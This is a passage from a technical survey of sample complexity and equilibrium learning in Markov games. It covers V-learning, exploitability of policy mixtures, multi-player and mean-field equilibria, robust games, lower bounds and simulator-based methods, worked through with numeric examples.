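The inequality holds because an opponent who must choose one ν for all k cannot do better than an opponent who best-responds to each μ^k separately. By the same argument, V^{†,ν̂} is at most the average of the V^{†,ν^k}. Subtracting gives

Expl(μ̂,ν̂) ≤ (1/K) Σ_k Expl(μ^k,ν^k) = Regret(K)/K

An opponent might watch the first few moves of an episode and guess which k the player drew. The proof covers this case because the minimum can include history-dependent policies, which do no better than Markov policies against a single Markov policy μ^k.

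A mixture of policies can be much less exploitable than the policies in it. In the earlier matching pennies cycle, for example, every pair of policies has an exploitability of 2. The mixture has an exploitability of zero, because each player plays heads for half the cycle and tails for the other half.

The drawback is storage. In the small game with S = 10, A = B = 4 and H = 5, a policy consists of HSA = 200 numbers, so storing the policies from a million episodes takes 200 million numbers per player. Updating the policy only when a visit count doubles reduces this to at most about 17,000 different policies, or 3.4 million numbers per player.

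Averaging the mixture's action probabilities in every state gives a single Markov policy, which is equivalent to the mixture in a one-step game but can be much more exploitable in a game with more steps. Suppose the max-player chooses one of ten doors and then one of two buttons behind it, only one of which gives a reward of 1, and the min-player has no influence. Policy k goes through door k and presses the correct button there, but it would press the wrong button behind every other door. All ten policies are optimal, and so is their uniform mixture. The averaged policy picks a door at random and then presses the correct button with probability 1/10. Its expected reward is 0.1, so its exploitability is 0.9.

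The problem is that each policy gets equal weight even in states it never reaches. Weighting each policy by how often it reaches a state would fix this example. In general, however, those frequencies also depend on the opponent, and no single set of weights reproduces the mixture against every opponent.

### One fixed deviation for all episodes

Mixtures need less than a bound on regret. Bai and Jin define the weak regret, in which each player has to use the same deviation in all K episodes:

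WeakRegret(K) = max_μ Σ_k V^{μ,ν^k} − min_ν Σ_k V^{μ^k,ν}

The weak regret, which uses the same deviation in every episode, is never larger than the regret, where the deviation can change with every episode. Over 1,000 episodes of the matching pennies cycle, the regret is 2,000 and the weak regret is zero. If the deviations may depend on history, the weak regret divided by the number of episodes K equals the exploitability of the mixture. A small weak regret therefore means that the mixture has low exploitability, but every policy in it may still be as exploitable as possible.

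Adding and subtracting the payoffs from actual play splits the weak regret into one part per player:

[max_μ Σ_k V^{μ,ν^k} − Σ_k V^{μ^k,ν^k}] + [Σ_k V^{μ^k,ν^k} − min_ν Σ_k V^{μ^k,ν}]

Each bracket is what a player lost by not using the best fixed policy in hindsight. So if each player separately runs an algorithm that keeps this loss small against any opponent, the mixture approaches an equilibrium. Bai and Jin show that this works when each player acts only once per episode, with a weak regret of order √(S(A+B)T). The bound contains A + B instead of AB because each player learns only about its own actions. Their method needs unbiased estimates of the rewards that untried actions would have given, and they found no way to obtain these in longer games.

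Bai and colleagues then proved that the plan fails for longer games if the algorithm must run in polynomial time and cope with every possible opponent. Such an algorithm could also work out which bits of a string determine a noisy even-or-odd signal. Cryptographers assume that this problem, called learning parity with noise, is hard. The way around this result is to handle each state separately and analyze only the case in which both players use the same method.

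### V-learning

Nash V-learning, introduced by Bai and colleagues, outputs policies within ε of equilibrium after about H⁶S(A+B)/ε² episodes. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) generalized the method and reduced the number to H⁵S·max(A,B)/ε².

The building block is an adversarial bandit algorithm. It repeatedly chooses one of A actions and observes only the loss of the action it chose, while the losses may change arbitrarily between rounds. V-learning gives each player a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. The min-player receives 1 − r as its reward, so that both players maximize. At every step of an episode, each player does the following without seeing the other's action:

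1. It draws an action from its current policy for the state s, and observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It raises the state's visit count to t and updates its value estimate to (1 − α_t) times the old estimate plus α_t [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t], where α_t = (H+1)/(H+t). The value it uses elsewhere is this estimate, capped at the largest reward still possible.
3. It gives the state's bandit algorithm the loss [H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)]/H for the action it played, and the bandit algorithm returns a new policy for that state.

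Jin and colleagues use follow-the-regularized-leader, a standard bandit method. It divides each observed loss by the probability of the action taken, which makes the estimate correct on average, and keeps a weighted total of these estimates for each action. Actions with a lower total become exponentially more likely.

After t visits to a state, the weighted average loss of the policies played there exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most order √(HAι/t), where ι is again a logarithm. A appears because each visit reveals the loss of only one of the A actions. B does not appear because the player does not need to know which of the opponent's actions caused a loss. VI-ULCB and Nash-VI keep a visit count for each state and joint action, while V-learning keeps one for each state.

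The bonus β_t is of order √(H³Aι/t) for the max-player, with B in place of A for the min-player. To bound the total error, let δ_h^k be the gap between the upper value and a matching lower value in the state that comes up at step h of episode k. (The lower values exist only in the proof.) If earlier episodes k_1, …, k_t visited the same state at that step, then

δ_h^k ≤ Σ_{i=1}^{t} α_t^i δ_{h+1}^{k_i} + c√(H³Aι/t)

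Here α_t^i is the weight of the i-th visit in the running average, and c is a constant. The error in a state is thus an average of the errors one step later, plus a term that shrinks as visits to the state accumulate. When we sum over all episodes, each later error enters with a total weight of at most 1 + 1/H, which compounds to less than 2.72 over H steps. The last term adds up to at most order √(H³Aι) · √(SK) per step, by the same sum over counts as for VI-ULCB but with S counts instead of SAB. Multiplying by H steps and dividing by K gives an exploitability of order

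√(H⁵SAι/K)

where A now stands for the larger of the two numbers of actions.

For ε = 0.1 in the small game, ignoring constants and logarithms, V-learning's bound is 12.5 million episodes, compared with 2 million for the leading term of Nash-VI's bound. With 100 actions per player instead of four, these become about 310 million and 1.25 billion. V-learning has the smaller bound when both players have more than H² actions (25 here). It also needs much less computation, because it updates one value and one bandit policy per step and never solves a matrix game.

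Jin and colleagues trace one of the two extra factors of H to the weights α_t^i, which are much larger for recent visits. With H = 5, the latest 50 of 100 visits carry about 98% of the weight. This weighting limits the influence of outdated value estimates but makes the averages noisier. A sharper analysis might remove the other factor.

### A policy that jumps back through training

V-learning's guarantee does not cover the policies it plays during training, because the bandit guarantee in each state covers only the weighted average of past policies, and the current policy can keep cycling. Liu and colleagues note that the policies played during training can be arbitrarily poor, so the method has no regret bound of order √T.

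Playing that average is harder than it sounds. The value estimate for a state combines results from many earlier episodes, and each result includes the estimated value of the next state as it stood in that episode. To earn this value, the player has to continue as it would have continued at that point in training. The output policy of V-learning therefore works as follows:

1. Before the episode, the player draws a number k between 1 and K.
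2. In each state, it looks up the episodes before k that visited this state at this step and picks one of them with the weights α_t^i.
3. It sets k to the number of that episode, plays the policy the state had then, and carries the new k into the next step.

For example, the player may draw episode 800, act in the first state as in episode 742, and act in the second as in episode 655, going further back in training at each step. The resulting policy is a nested mixture. It is not Markov, because two players in the same state at the same step can have different values of the episode index k, depending on how they got there.

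An opponent can infer something about k from earlier moves. The guarantee still holds, because the proof covers even an opponent who learns the drawn episode as soon as each step is over. But this information does make exploitability harder to measure. Backward induction over states finds a best response to a Markov policy, whereas a best response to a nested mixture also depends on what the history reveals about k.

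The player also has to store its policies from all K episodes, which Jin and colleagues put at order HSAK numbers. For 12.5 million episodes of the small game, that is 2.5 billion numbers per player. Recording only the policy that changes at each step would reduce this to 250 million.

In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to V-learning allows a Markov output policy with the same guarantee. Jin and colleagues keep the smaller of the old and new values at each update, so a value estimate never rises. In each state, the final policy is the average of the past policies with the weights α_t^i, stored in 200 numbers per player. The players are not fully independent, because each player's average in a state stops at the last visit that lowered the other player's value estimate. They have to exchange these visit numbers once, at the end.

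This averaging avoids the problem with the ten doors for two reasons. First, a policy enters the average in a state only through episodes that visited the state, so a policy that never opens a door does not affect the average behind it. Second, the estimates never increase, so the final value of the next state is at most the value the player used at any earlier visit. The player can therefore use one continuation for all the past policies in the average, without remembering which episode it is imitating.

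### The last iterate

Storing or averaging past policies is awkward when each policy is a large neural network, and it does not help a player who faces real opponents while still learning. In these cases the relevant policies are the last iterate, the pair currently in use.

A regret bound gives little information about which of the learned policies is close to equilibrium. If the regret over a million episodes is 10,000, the average exploitability is 0.01. With H = 5, the policies from up to 2,000 of these episodes, including the last, could still have the maximum exploitability of 5.

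Cai, Luo and colleagues, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023), point out that V-learning's bandit algorithms belong to a family that cycles even in matrix games. Their algorithm resembles V-learning without the bonus, but adds a gradually weakening pull towards random play. The players again learn separately, without communicating. After t steps, the exploitability of the current policies is of order t^{−1/8} in matrix games and t^{−1/(9+ν)} in Markov games, where ν is any positive number. A smaller ν gives a faster rate but increases another factor in the bound, L^{2+1/ν}, where L is again the longest average travel time between two states. With L = 10, this factor is 1,000 for ν = 1 and a trillion for ν = 0.1.

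In October 2026, Zhang improved the rate to t^{−1/4} under the same assumption that L is finite. With high probability, the current policies at every step t satisfy

Expl(x_t,y_t) ≤ (A+B)(L+1)^{1/4} / [(1−γ)^{9/4}(t+1)^{1/4}]

up to constants and logarithms, where x_t and y_t are the two players' policies and γ is the discount factor. The table compares this rate with the earlier ones. Its last column shows how many times as many steps each bound requires to halve the exploitability:

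| Result | Policies it covers | Exploitability | Steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | at the end of the run | t^{−1/8} | 256 times |
| Chen and colleagues | at the end, on average over runs | t^{−1/8} | 256 times |
| Cai and colleagues | at every step | t^{−1/(9+ν)} | more than 512 times |
| Zhang | at every step | t^{−1/4} | 16 times |

The bound for V-learning's nested mixture requires only four times as many episodes. Zhang's bound also has large constants. With A = B = 4, γ = 0.9 and L = 10, it falls below 10, the largest possible exploitability, only after about 4.5 billion steps, even ignoring the logarithms and hidden constants.

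The proof rests on the inequality given earlier, which bounds exploitability by the errors in the one-step matrix games and in the value estimates. Let w(s) be an estimate of (1−γ)V^⋆(s), the value of the game scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In each state, w defines a matrix game with the payoffs

M_s(a,b) = (1−γ) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a,b) w(s′)

As before, Δ is the largest exploitability of the current policies in any of these games. The other error, δ, is the Bellman residual, the largest difference in any state between w(s) and the value of the matrix game there. The inequality is

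Expl(x,y) ≤ 2/(1−γ)² · (Δ + δ)

To see why, let u(s) be the scaled value of a best response to y, and let D be the largest amount by which u(s) exceeds w(s). In the matrix game M_s, no action earns more than w(s) + δ + Δ against y. Replacing w by u in the payoffs raises them by at most γD, and the best action then earns exactly u(s). So D ≤ Δ + δ + γD, which gives D ≤ (Δ + δ)/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for the other player, which accounts for the factor of 2. Undoing the scaling divides the bound by 1 − γ once more.

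The exponent 1/4 follows from Zhang's three learning rates. Regularization of strength θ leaves an exploitability proportional to θ, and averaging out the noise to that accuracy takes about 1/θ² observations. The slower policies and the still slower value estimates each add a factor of 1/θ, so weakening the regularization to θ takes about 1/θ⁴ revisions of the values. As a result, θ falls like t^{−1/4}.

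A faster rate would probably require the players to have more information. Zhang cites a lower bound of order t^{−1/4} by Fiegel and colleagues (2025), in a mean-square sense, for players who learn independently in matrix games. Faster rates are possible if the players can see each other's actions.

Zhang's theorem does not carry over directly to episodic games. Its game is endless and discounted, so 1/(1−γ) takes the place of H, and its exploitability is the largest over all starting states, not the value at s_1. An episodic game could be made endless by returning to s_1 after step H, but L would then be finite only if every state at every step were reachable whatever the players did. The game with ten doors violates this condition when a player always picks the same door.

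For discounted games without this assumption, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker property called path convergence, at a rate of t^{−1/10}. It measures how exploitable the current policies are in the states reached during play, assuming that both players follow an equilibrium from the next step on. A player who would play badly in a state that is never reached can have zero error on this measure and still be highly exploitable, because a best responder may be able to steer the game there. Cai and colleagues left open whether independent players can explore an arbitrary game and also have their current policies converge to equilibrium. Zhang's result does not answer this, since it still requires every state to be reachable.

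## Games with more than two players or without opposed interests

Nash-VI lets the players coordinate while they collect data but returns a separate policy for each player. Switching from coordinated to independent play is safe because the game has two players with opposed interests.

To see why, let π be a joint policy in a two-player zero-sum game, and let μ and ν be the policies that result when each player draws its own part of π independently. Suppose π is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε, so that neither player can gain more than ε by committing in advance to a different policy. Then, with all values taken at s_1,

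V^{†,ν} − ε ≤ V^π ≤ V^{μ,†} + ε

The left inequality is the max-player's condition and the right one is the min-player's. The value of coordinated play, V^π, drops out when we combine them:

V^{†,ν} − V^{μ,†} ≤ 2ε

The left side is the exploitability of (μ,ν). *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) gives this argument for Markov joint policies. The argument works because V^π is both what the max-player earns and what the min-player loses. If the players' payoffs are not opposed, the middle contains two different values that do not cancel.

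### A crossing without a traffic light

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. The table gives the row driver's payoff first and the column driver's second.

| | Column goes | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.2 |
| Row waits | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A traffic light picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to wait. Each driver then averages a payoff of 0.6. A driver who ignores the light and always goes gets 0.5, and one who always waits gets 0.2. Obeying the light is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and neither driver can gain by committing to another policy.

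Without the light, if each driver keeps its own part of the joint policy, each independently goes half the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so the average payoff falls to (0 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.35. A driver who always goes still gets 0.5, a gain of 0.15. Over an episode with H crossings, the gain is 0.15H, compared with zero under the coordinated policy.

The game has Nash equilibria. One driver can always go while the other always waits, or each can independently go with probability 0.8, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.2. If the drivers independently follow their own parts of the coordinated policy, they don't play any of these equilibria.

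A zero-sum game with three players can have the same problem. If we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the two drivers' combined payoff, the game becomes zero-sum, but the drivers still face the same decision.

Kalogiannis and Panageas studied multi-player games in which each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from two-player games with its neighbours, all players' rewards add up to zero, and in each state only one player's action determines the next state. They found that if each player independently follows its own part of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' policies still form an approximate Nash equilibrium. This result fails in general when two or more players control the transitions in the same state.

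### What a multi-player bound certifies

For m players, let V_i^π be player i's value under the joint policy π, and let π_{−i} be the joint policy of everyone else. A typical multi-player theorem guarantees that, for every player i,

V_i^{†,π_{−i}} − V_i^π ≤ ε

This has the same form as the condition for an ε-Nash equilibrium, except that π may be a coordinated policy. The bound assumes that the other players keep coordinating with each other and that the deviating player chooses its new policy before learning what π would have it do.

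The second assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a coordinator in rock-paper-scissors draws one of the three moves at random and tells both players to play it. If both obey, every round is a draw. A player who instead commits to paper before hearing the move also averages 0, so the gain in the theorem is zero. But a player who hears the move first can win every round by playing whatever beats it.

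A correlated equilibrium is stricter and rules this out, because no player may gain by changing its action after hearing the recommendation. The traffic light is also a correlated equilibrium, since a driver with a red light would get 0 by going. So even with a correlated equilibrium, a player can gain by deviating once the players stop coordinating.

### Computing an equilibrium and learning one

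Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete. This result assumes the payoffs are known, so it implies nothing about how much data a learner needs. If each player has four actions and rewards are deterministic, trying each of the 16 action pairs once reveals every payoff, and finding an equilibrium then requires only computation.

In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, m, even with unlimited computing power. This follows from lower bounds by Chen and others (2015) and Rubinstein (2016), cited in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021). It holds even if the game has one step, each player has two actions and the payoffs contain no noise.

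Liu and colleagues match this exponential growth from above with a multi-player version of Nash-VI. It keeps upper and lower values for every player and, in each state, plays an equilibrium of the one-step game defined by the upper values. This can be a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, and the final policy is an approximate equilibrium of the same type. The algorithm needs on the order of

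H⁴S² · A_1A_2⋯A_m / ε²

episodes, where A_i is the number of player i's actions. Only the versions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria run in polynomial time.

The bound has the same larger powers of H and S as VI-ULCB's bound because Nash-VI's refinements do not carry over to general-sum games. Nash-VI's smaller bonus relies on a single value function V^⋆, which a general-sum game does not have because its equilibria can have different values, as they do at the crossing.

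### Replacing the product with a maximum

The product of the players' action counts appears in sample bounds when an algorithm estimates what happens after every joint action. V-learning avoids this product because each player's bandit algorithms learn only about that player's own actions. These algorithms guarantee that no fixed action would have done much better, and when this holds for every player, the result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To play it, the players have to share their random draws of past episodes, although in a two-player zero-sum game they can draw separately.

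Song and colleagues prove that about H⁵S·max A_i/ε² episodes are enough, and Jin and colleagues independently prove the same rate. The bound depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, max A_i, because every episode provides data for all players at once. The table uses the small game from before, with S = 10, H = 5, four actions per player and ε = 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms.

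| Players | Joint actions | Multi-player Nash-VI | V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 100 million | 12.5 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.4 billion | 12.5 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | 6.6 trillion | 12.5 million |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 12.5 million |

Multi-player Nash-VI can find a Nash equilibrium with these episodes, while V-learning finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Learning a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a coarse one, takes more episodes, about H⁶S·max A_i²/ε² by Song and colleagues' analysis, or 250 million here. For this, each bandit algorithm has to do well against every rule of the form "whenever you would play a, play b instead".

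Learning a Nash equilibrium is tractable for many players if the game is a potential game. In the method of Song and colleagues, each player in turn learns a near-best response while the others stay fixed, and the player with the most to gain switches to it. Each switch raises the game's potential function by an amount of order ε, so the number of switches is at most of order Φ_max/ε, where Φ_max is an upper bound on the potential function and is at most Hm. The method needs about Φ_max H³S·ΣA_i/ε³ episodes in total. This depends on the sum of the players' action counts A_i, rather than the maximum, because the players take turns learning. For 20 players in the small game, the total is 10 billion episodes.

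The method described earlier for turning V-learning's nested mixture into a Markov policy covers only two-player zero-sum games. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) obtains Markov policies with an algorithm that repeatedly collects fresh data with all its past policies, a technique called policy replay. The algorithm requires about H⁶S²·max A_i/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the small game, that is 625 million episodes, compared with about 200 trillion under an earlier bound by Daskalakis and others (2022).

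### Separate features for each player

With linear features, a bound can depend on the number of features d instead of the number of states S. But if the features describe the joint action, d in an unstructured finite game is S times the product of all players' action counts, so the bound depends on that product again.

Cui and colleagues instead give each player features that depend only on the state and that player's own action. They assume that each player's value for an action, averaged over the other players' actions, is linear in these features. A finite game then has feature dimension d = S·max A_i, and learning a coarse correlated equilibrium takes about m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ episodes.

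This trade-off is unfavorable when the features carry no useful structure. In the small game, where d is 40, the bound is larger than that of multi-player Nash-VI unless there are at least 28 players. The method is worthwhile only if a few features describe a game with very many states.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses policy replay and improves the dependence on accuracy to 1/ε², but its bound grows with the number of actions, unlike that of Cui and colleagues. Both results assume that the values stay linear when the other players use policies from a certain class. For Wang and colleagues, this class contains policies that pick the action with the highest linear score, while for Cui and colleagues it depends on the algorithm and is generally more complicated. The class has to be restricted, because a game that is linear for every possible policy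 is, as Wang and colleagues put it, "essentially tabular".

### When the dynamics may change

The results so far assume that transition probabilities are the same in training and in use. In a distributionally robust Markov game, they may differ, and each player judges a joint policy by its worst-case value over the allowed differences. For player i, up to a fraction ρ_i of the probability may move to other next states after every joint action. A player's gain from deviating is then the difference between its worst-case values with and without the deviation.

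When two players have opposed rewards, the change to the game that is worst for one may not be worst for the other, so their worst-case values need not add up to zero. Computing a robust Nash equilibrium can therefore be PPAD-hard even in a two-player zero-sum game, and recent work aims for robust coarse correlated equilibria instead.

Planning for worst-case transitions also makes it harder to avoid a dependence on the product of the players' action counts. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a small example. One next state is worth 0 and another is worth 1, and the other player's coin toss decides which one comes next. Up to half the probability can then shift from one state to the other. If play would lead to the good state, the worst-case value is 0.5, and if it would lead to the bad state, it is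 0, so the average over the coin toss is 0.25. A learner that ignores the other player's action sees a 50–50 chance of either state, which has a worst-case value of 0.

A single observed next state cannot correct this error, so Wang's algorithm asks a simulator for a batch of next states after the same joint action. It computes the worst case for the batch and passes the result to every player's bandit algorithm. With n next states in a batch, the average error is at most the range of the values divided by 2√n. The batch size and the number of rounds both grow like 1/ε², and the algorithm needs on the order of

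S · max A_i · H⁵D⁴/ε⁴

simulated transitions, where D is the largest over players of min(H, 1/ρ_i). The output is a Markov policy.

DR-NVI, a 2024 method that estimates the transitions for every joint action, needs about H³SD/ε² samples times the product of all the action counts. In the small game with ρ_i = 0.5 for every player, Wang's bound is lower when there are nine or more players. Both methods need a simulator that can start from any state, while the online bounds for ordinary games don't.

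*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) handles large state spaces with separate linear features for each player. Finding a robust coarse correlated equilibrium takes about H⁹d³/ε⁴ simulated transitions. The method avoids the product of the players' action counts by averaging over the other players' actions before applying the worst case. In Wang's example, this order gives the player 0 instead of 0.25, so it changes the game as well as the method of estimation. If no player can gain by deviating from a policy in one of these models, a player may still be able to gain in the other.

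Gai and Shi also cover learning from whole episodes, with regret of order d·max A_i·H²√K over K episodes. The learner must be able to play under the whole range of possible dynamics, because it may never encounter the worst case under the training dynamics alone.

### Very many similar players

Another way to avoid counting joint actions is to assume that the players are interchangeable. In a mean-field game, a player's rewards and transitions depend on its own state and action and on the fraction of players in each state. With infinitely many players, chance differences between individuals average out and one player cannot affect the fractions. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy that is a best response to the fractions that result when every player follows it.

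With a finite number N of players, the fractions fluctuate by about 1/√N, as in N coin tosses. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, turn this into a bound on how much one player can gain by deviating when everyone uses the mean-field equilibrium policy. The gain is at most of order

H² · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}) / √N

where L measures how much a difference in the fractions can grow in one step. If L = 1, the bound is H³/√N.

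For H = 5 and L = 1, ignoring constants, the bound falls below the largest possible gain of 5 only with more than 625 players, and it reaches 0.1 at about 1.6 million players. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts most multi-agent benchmarks at two to 25 agents, too few for such a bound to guarantee anything.

If L is greater than 1, the number of players required can grow exponentially with H. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which players are expected to split evenly between left and right. Chance makes one side slightly larger, and the transition rules increase the imbalance about fivefold every two steps. After on the order of log N steps, everyone is on the same side. The mean-field policy, which assumes an even split, loses reward in every later round. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, a player can gain an amount proportional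 to H by deviating.

They also prove that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete in general, so having very many players doesn't by itself make the computation easier.

These bounds assume an exact mean-field equilibrium, but a learned policy has errors. For policies learned from existing data, the theorem in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) adds two errors: the policy's exploitability in the infinite-player game, which more data can reduce, and a term of order H²/√N, which no amount of training reduces.

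### When only some players act

Mean-field methods often summarize the crowd by its average action, which is undefined when some players do not act. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, uses the fraction of players in each state instead. At every step, B of the N players act and the others change state according to a separate transition rule. All players share one policy and observe these fractions. Yang proves that one player can gain at most C/√N by deviating, where C does not depend on B.

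The theorem has the following assumptions:

- Small changes in the fractions cause only proportionally small changes in rewards, in both transition rules and in the policy.
- One step of acting brings players in different states closer together, whatever the policy. If ρ measures how much of the difference between them can remain, this means ρ < 1.
- Crowding lowers the value of a state by enough to rule out several equilibria.
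- The combined effect α is below 1, where α = (B/N)(ρ + L_P) + (1 − B/N)(ρ_0 + L_0). Here L_P measures how strongly the crowd affects the transitions of active players, and ρ_0 and L_0 are the corresponding numbers for idle players.

For example, let ρ = 0.6 and L_P = 0.2. If idle players stay where they are, then ρ_0 = 1 and L_0 = 0, and the last condition holds however few players act. If the crowd also moves idle players a little, with L_0 = 0.1, the condition holds only if more than a third of the players act at every step.

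Yang's formula for the crowding condition appears to have the wrong sign. As written, it requires the value of a state to rise when more players enter it, but Yang describes congestion, which would lower the value. According to Yang, this condition is needed for uniqueness, while the first two conditions support the bound on the gain from deviating.

The constant C also depends on the number of steps. If players act one at a time and each acts once, the game takes N steps, so C may grow with N and the theorem does not establish a 1/√N rate. Yang's first experiment has this form, with players choosing among five resources that lose value as they fill up. The error in the predicted fractions fell from 0.019 with 50 players to 0.003 with 2,000, at least as fast as 1/√N. The experiment measured how well the infinite-player model predicts the crowd, not how much a player could gain by deviating.

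## The least data any method needs

An upper bound such as Nash-VI's H³SAB/ε² gives a number of episodes that is enough, but a better method might need far fewer. A lower bound is a number of episodes below which every method fails on at least one game. For two-player zero-sum Markov games, the lower bound is of order H³S(A+B)/ε². Ignoring constants, that is 1 million episodes for the small game with S = 10, A = B = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1.

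### A game with only one real player

The lower bound comes from games in which the min-player's B actions all do the same thing. The min-player can then never gain by deviating, so exploitability is the max-player's shortfall from the best possible reward. A method that works for all games must therefore solve every single-agent problem with S states and A actions. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that this takes at least on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes.

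Exchanging the players' roles gives a lower bound of H³SB/ε². A method must work on both kinds of game, so it needs at least the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum. The lower bound on the number of policy updates carries over from single-agent learning in the same way.

Bai and Jin earlier listed a weaker bound of H²S(A+B)/ε² episodes. The stronger bound has an extra factor of H because the transition probabilities can differ from step to step in the games described here.

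### Searching for one good action

The hard problem in the proof has four states in its simplest form. The player starts in a waiting state and may stay there for the first part of the episode. When it leaves, it enters a decision state and picks one of A actions. It then moves to a good or a bad state, each with probability 1/2, and stays there until the end. Only the good state gives reward, 1 per step, and rewards start late enough that waiting does not reduce the total.

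The one exception is that taking a certain hidden action at a certain hidden step leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + Δ. To find it, the player has to try every combination of departure time and action.

With more states, the decision state becomes the root of a tree. Each action leads to a different branch, and the choice that matters comes at the leaves. At least half of the states in the tree are leaves, so there are on the order of HSA combinations of step, leaf and action.

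If the good state gives reward for R steps, the hidden combination has value (1/2 + Δ)R and every other combination has value R/2. With ΔR = 2ε, a policy is within ε of the best only if it uses the hidden combination at least half the time. Since R is a fixed fraction of H, Δ is of order ε/H.

Checking one combination is like telling a fair coin from one that shows heads with probability 1/2 + Δ. After t tosses, the expected numbers of heads differ by tΔ, while each count typically deviates from its expected value by about √t/2. The coins can be told apart reliably only when t is well above 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.05, 100 tosses give an expected 55 heads instead of 50, but the typical deviation is also about 5. With 1,600 tosses, the expected counts are 880 and 800, and the typical deviation is about 20. Halving Δ quadruples the number of tosses needed.

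This argument has to hold for every learner, including one that plans each episode using all the earlier ones. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues therefore compare each problem with a reference problem that has no hidden combination. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily two probability distributions can be told apart from data. The two problems differ only at the hidden combination, so the divergence between the full training records is the expected number of visits to that combination times the divergence of a single visit, which is about 2Δ².

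A learner that usually succeeds has to recommend the hidden combination when it exists. In the reference problem, it cannot recommend more than a few combinations with high probability. For nearly every combination, its behaviour in the two problems must therefore differ, and this requires on the order of 1/Δ², or H²/ε², visits. An episode tests only one combination, so the total is

HSA · H²/ε² = H³SA/ε²

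episodes, multiplied by log(1/δ) if the learner may fail with probability at most δ.

The basic form of the theorem assumes that the episode has at least three times as many steps as the tree has levels. A tree with two levels needs at least six steps, but the small game has five, so the 1 million figure illustrates the formula and is not a strict limit for that game.

### The remaining distance

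Nash-VI's leading term exceeds the lower bound by a factor of AB/(A+B), which is 2 in the small game and 50 with 100 actions per player. V-learning, which needs H⁵S·max(A,B)/ε² episodes, has the right dependence on the actions but too many factors of H. The table shows the leading terms for S = 10, H = 5 and ε = 0.1:

| Actions per player | Lower bound | Nash-VI | V-learning | Best upper bound ÷ lower bound |
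|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 million | 2 million | 12.5 million | 2 |
| 25 | 6.25 million | 78 million | 78 million | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25 million | 1.25 billion | 312 million | 12.5 |

With equal numbers of actions, the gap grows until each player has H² actions and then stays at H²/2. V-learning shows that learning by play does not inherently require a factor of AB in the amount of data. It remains open whether one method can achieve both the A + B and H³ factors.

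### What a simulator changes

The answer is yes if the learner has a simulator that accepts any state, step and joint action and returns a random next state. The obvious way to use one is to query every joint action equally often, estimate the game and compute an equilibrium of the estimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length survey by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), reports that this takes about H³/ε² queries per combination of step, state and joint action. In the small game, that is 12,500 queries for each of 800 combinations, or 10 million in total. This is the number of steps in 2 million episodes, which matches Nash-VI's leading term.

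Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, avoid the product AB with an algorithm called Q-FTRL. It starts at the last step of the game and finishes each step before moving to the one before. For each step, it goes through K rounds:

1. For every state and each of its own actions, each player makes one query. The opponent's action in the query is a random draw from the opponent's current policy.
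2. The player adds the result, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, to a running average for that action.
3. It makes actions with higher averages exponentially more likely, using follow-the-regularized-leader as V-learning does.

After the last round, each player's final policy for that step is a weighted average of its policies. The value estimate for the previous step is a weighted average of the results, plus a bonus.

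As in V-learning, the players learn only how their own actions do on average against the opponent's current policy. A round at one step therefore costs S(A+B) queries instead of SAB. With K of order H³/ε², the total is about

H⁴S(A+B)/ε²

queries. In the small game, 12,500 rounds of 400 queries make 5 million, the same number of steps as in 1 million episodes. The corresponding lower bound is H⁴S·max(A,B)/ε² queries, so Q-FTRL is optimal up to a factor of 2, constants and logarithms. The guarantee also holds for every ε up to H, without a burn-in.

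Q-FTRL also avoids both of V-learning's extra factors of H. One comes from V-learning's heavy weighting of recent visits. In Q-FTRL the estimates of later values are already final, so recent rounds need only slightly more weight, by a factor that grows like log K instead of H. Q-FTRL avoids the other factor by using a bonus that depends on the variance of the estimates, as in Nash-VI. The bonus at each step is of order (variance + H)/√(KH). Over an episode, the variances and the H terms each add up to order H², so the bonuses total about H²/√(KH) = √(H³/K), which equals ε when K = H³/ε².

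### Why learning by play is harder

A learner that has to play the game cannot work backwards this way. It reaches step 5 only by playing steps 1 to 4, and the states it sees there depend on the policies for those earlier steps, which it has not yet learned. Li and colleagues note that running their procedure, Q-FTRL, through ordinary play would waste information.

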